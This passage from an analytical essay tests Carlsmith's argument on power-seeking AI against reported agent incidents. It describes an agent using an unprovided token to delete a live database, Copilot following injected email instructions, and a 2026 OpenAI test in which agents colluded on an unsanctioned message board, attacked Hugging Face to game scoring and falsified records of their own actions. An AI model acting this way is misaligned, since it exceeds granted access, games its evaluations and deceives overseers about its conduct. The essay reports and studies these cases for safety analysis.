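In current products, the person who answers an approval prompt is the closest equivalent to the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved an obviously dangerous command, even though nobody had tried to persuade them. The gatekeeper has one important decision to make and knows that the other side wants to win, whereas a programmer may have dozens of small decisions to make while thinking about something else. The cases provide little evidence about whether a far more intelligent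 AI could persuade an attentive person to grant it access, but an AI may seldom need to persuade anyone if people grant access this readily.

### Power-seeking and access granted in advance

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a more detailed argument in which the AI is the adversary. Carlsmith considers systems that make plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at some powerful skill, such as hacking or scientific research. If such a system has a goal that its designers didn't intend, he expects it by default to seek money, computing resources or freedom from interference, because these make many different goals easier to achieve. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from this by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

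Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from other harmful behaviour. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a problem with its goals, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the AI isn't trying to gain or keep power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to plan the supply better, or resisted attempts to remove it. He thinks harm from a system that doesn't seek power is easier to contain, partly because the system can only do as much damage as its existing power allows.

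That limit gives much less protection if people grant broad access in advance. The agent at PocketOS could destroy a live database without seeking any lasting power, because a file contained a token for the whole account. Carlsmith uses the example of Bob, a contractor whom a company can safely hire even if they don't share all the same goals, partly because it doesn't give him access to its bank account. The token gave the PocketOS agent comparable access.

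Broad access would also let a power-seeking system avoid some of the actions most likely to attract attention. Breaking into a payment system might set off an alarm, but using a payment tool the company supplied looks like normal business. Carlsmith expects people to deploy systems that seem very useful in testing, though not ones they know to be plainly useless or disobedient. He thinks they will do so even when they suspect some risk, because profit and competition make it hard to hold back. The cases support this part of his argument fairly well, though on a much smaller scale. Companies connected agents to customer accounts and live databases because this saved work, and often restricted the access only after something went wrong.

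However, careless permissions don't show that a model seeks power. Most of the cases would look the same if the model had no goals beyond the current request. Meta's tool sent links where thieves asked it to, and Copilot followed instructions in an email. Both gave power to a human attacker. The PocketOS agent took a credential that nobody had given it, which somewhat resembles the unauthorised access among Carlsmith's examples. But it reportedly used the token for a single deletion, and there is no sign that it tried to keep the access or hide what it had done. The case is closer to the faulty grid than to an AI that resists control.

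The cases are also weak evidence that models don't seek power. Carlsmith points out that most people won't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. When access is that easy to get, an ambitious agent and an unambitious one may both take it. An agent's behaviour reveals more about its aims when it has to decide whether to get around a real obstacle.

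### Break-ins during security tests

OpenAI's agents met such obstacles in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents, which were not part of a deployed product (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a known vulnerability in a target program and must break in and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were therefore told to attack a target, but not Hugging Face.

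The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

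The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the required proof, but they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained it. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They also studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale falsification.

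This incident is much stronger evidence about model conduct than the deletions at PocketOS and Replit. No outsider planted instructions, so it also shows that agents can escalate without an adversary prompting them. The agents did several things on Carlsmith's list of possible power-seeking behaviors, including hacking, coordinating with other AI systems without permission and interfering with monitoring. They did so because these actions were useful for another goal, as his argument predicts.

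This case still falls short of the scenario he fears. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and METR's account of the motive doesn't suggest that they wanted lasting control over people. The conditions were also unusual. The agents had a hacking task, some of them couldn't complete it honestly, and one of the models was an internal version that OpenAI called highly persistent. A support assistant that issues refunds rarely faces such conditions. The numbers don't give a rate for ordinary products, or even for this test, since many of the other agents may never have found the message board.

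Weak separation between programs contributed here as well. The agents could communicate because they all installed software through one shared service, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Cline's two jobs had similarly shared a cache. Better isolation would have made the collaboration harder, but it wouldn't have changed the agents' willingness to go beyond their task.

METR's investigation was also limited because the team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

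One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. It is hard to judge from one incident whether a clearer warning will come, but knowing why the agents behaved as they did would help. To find out, outside researchers would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to METR as reported by The Decoder.
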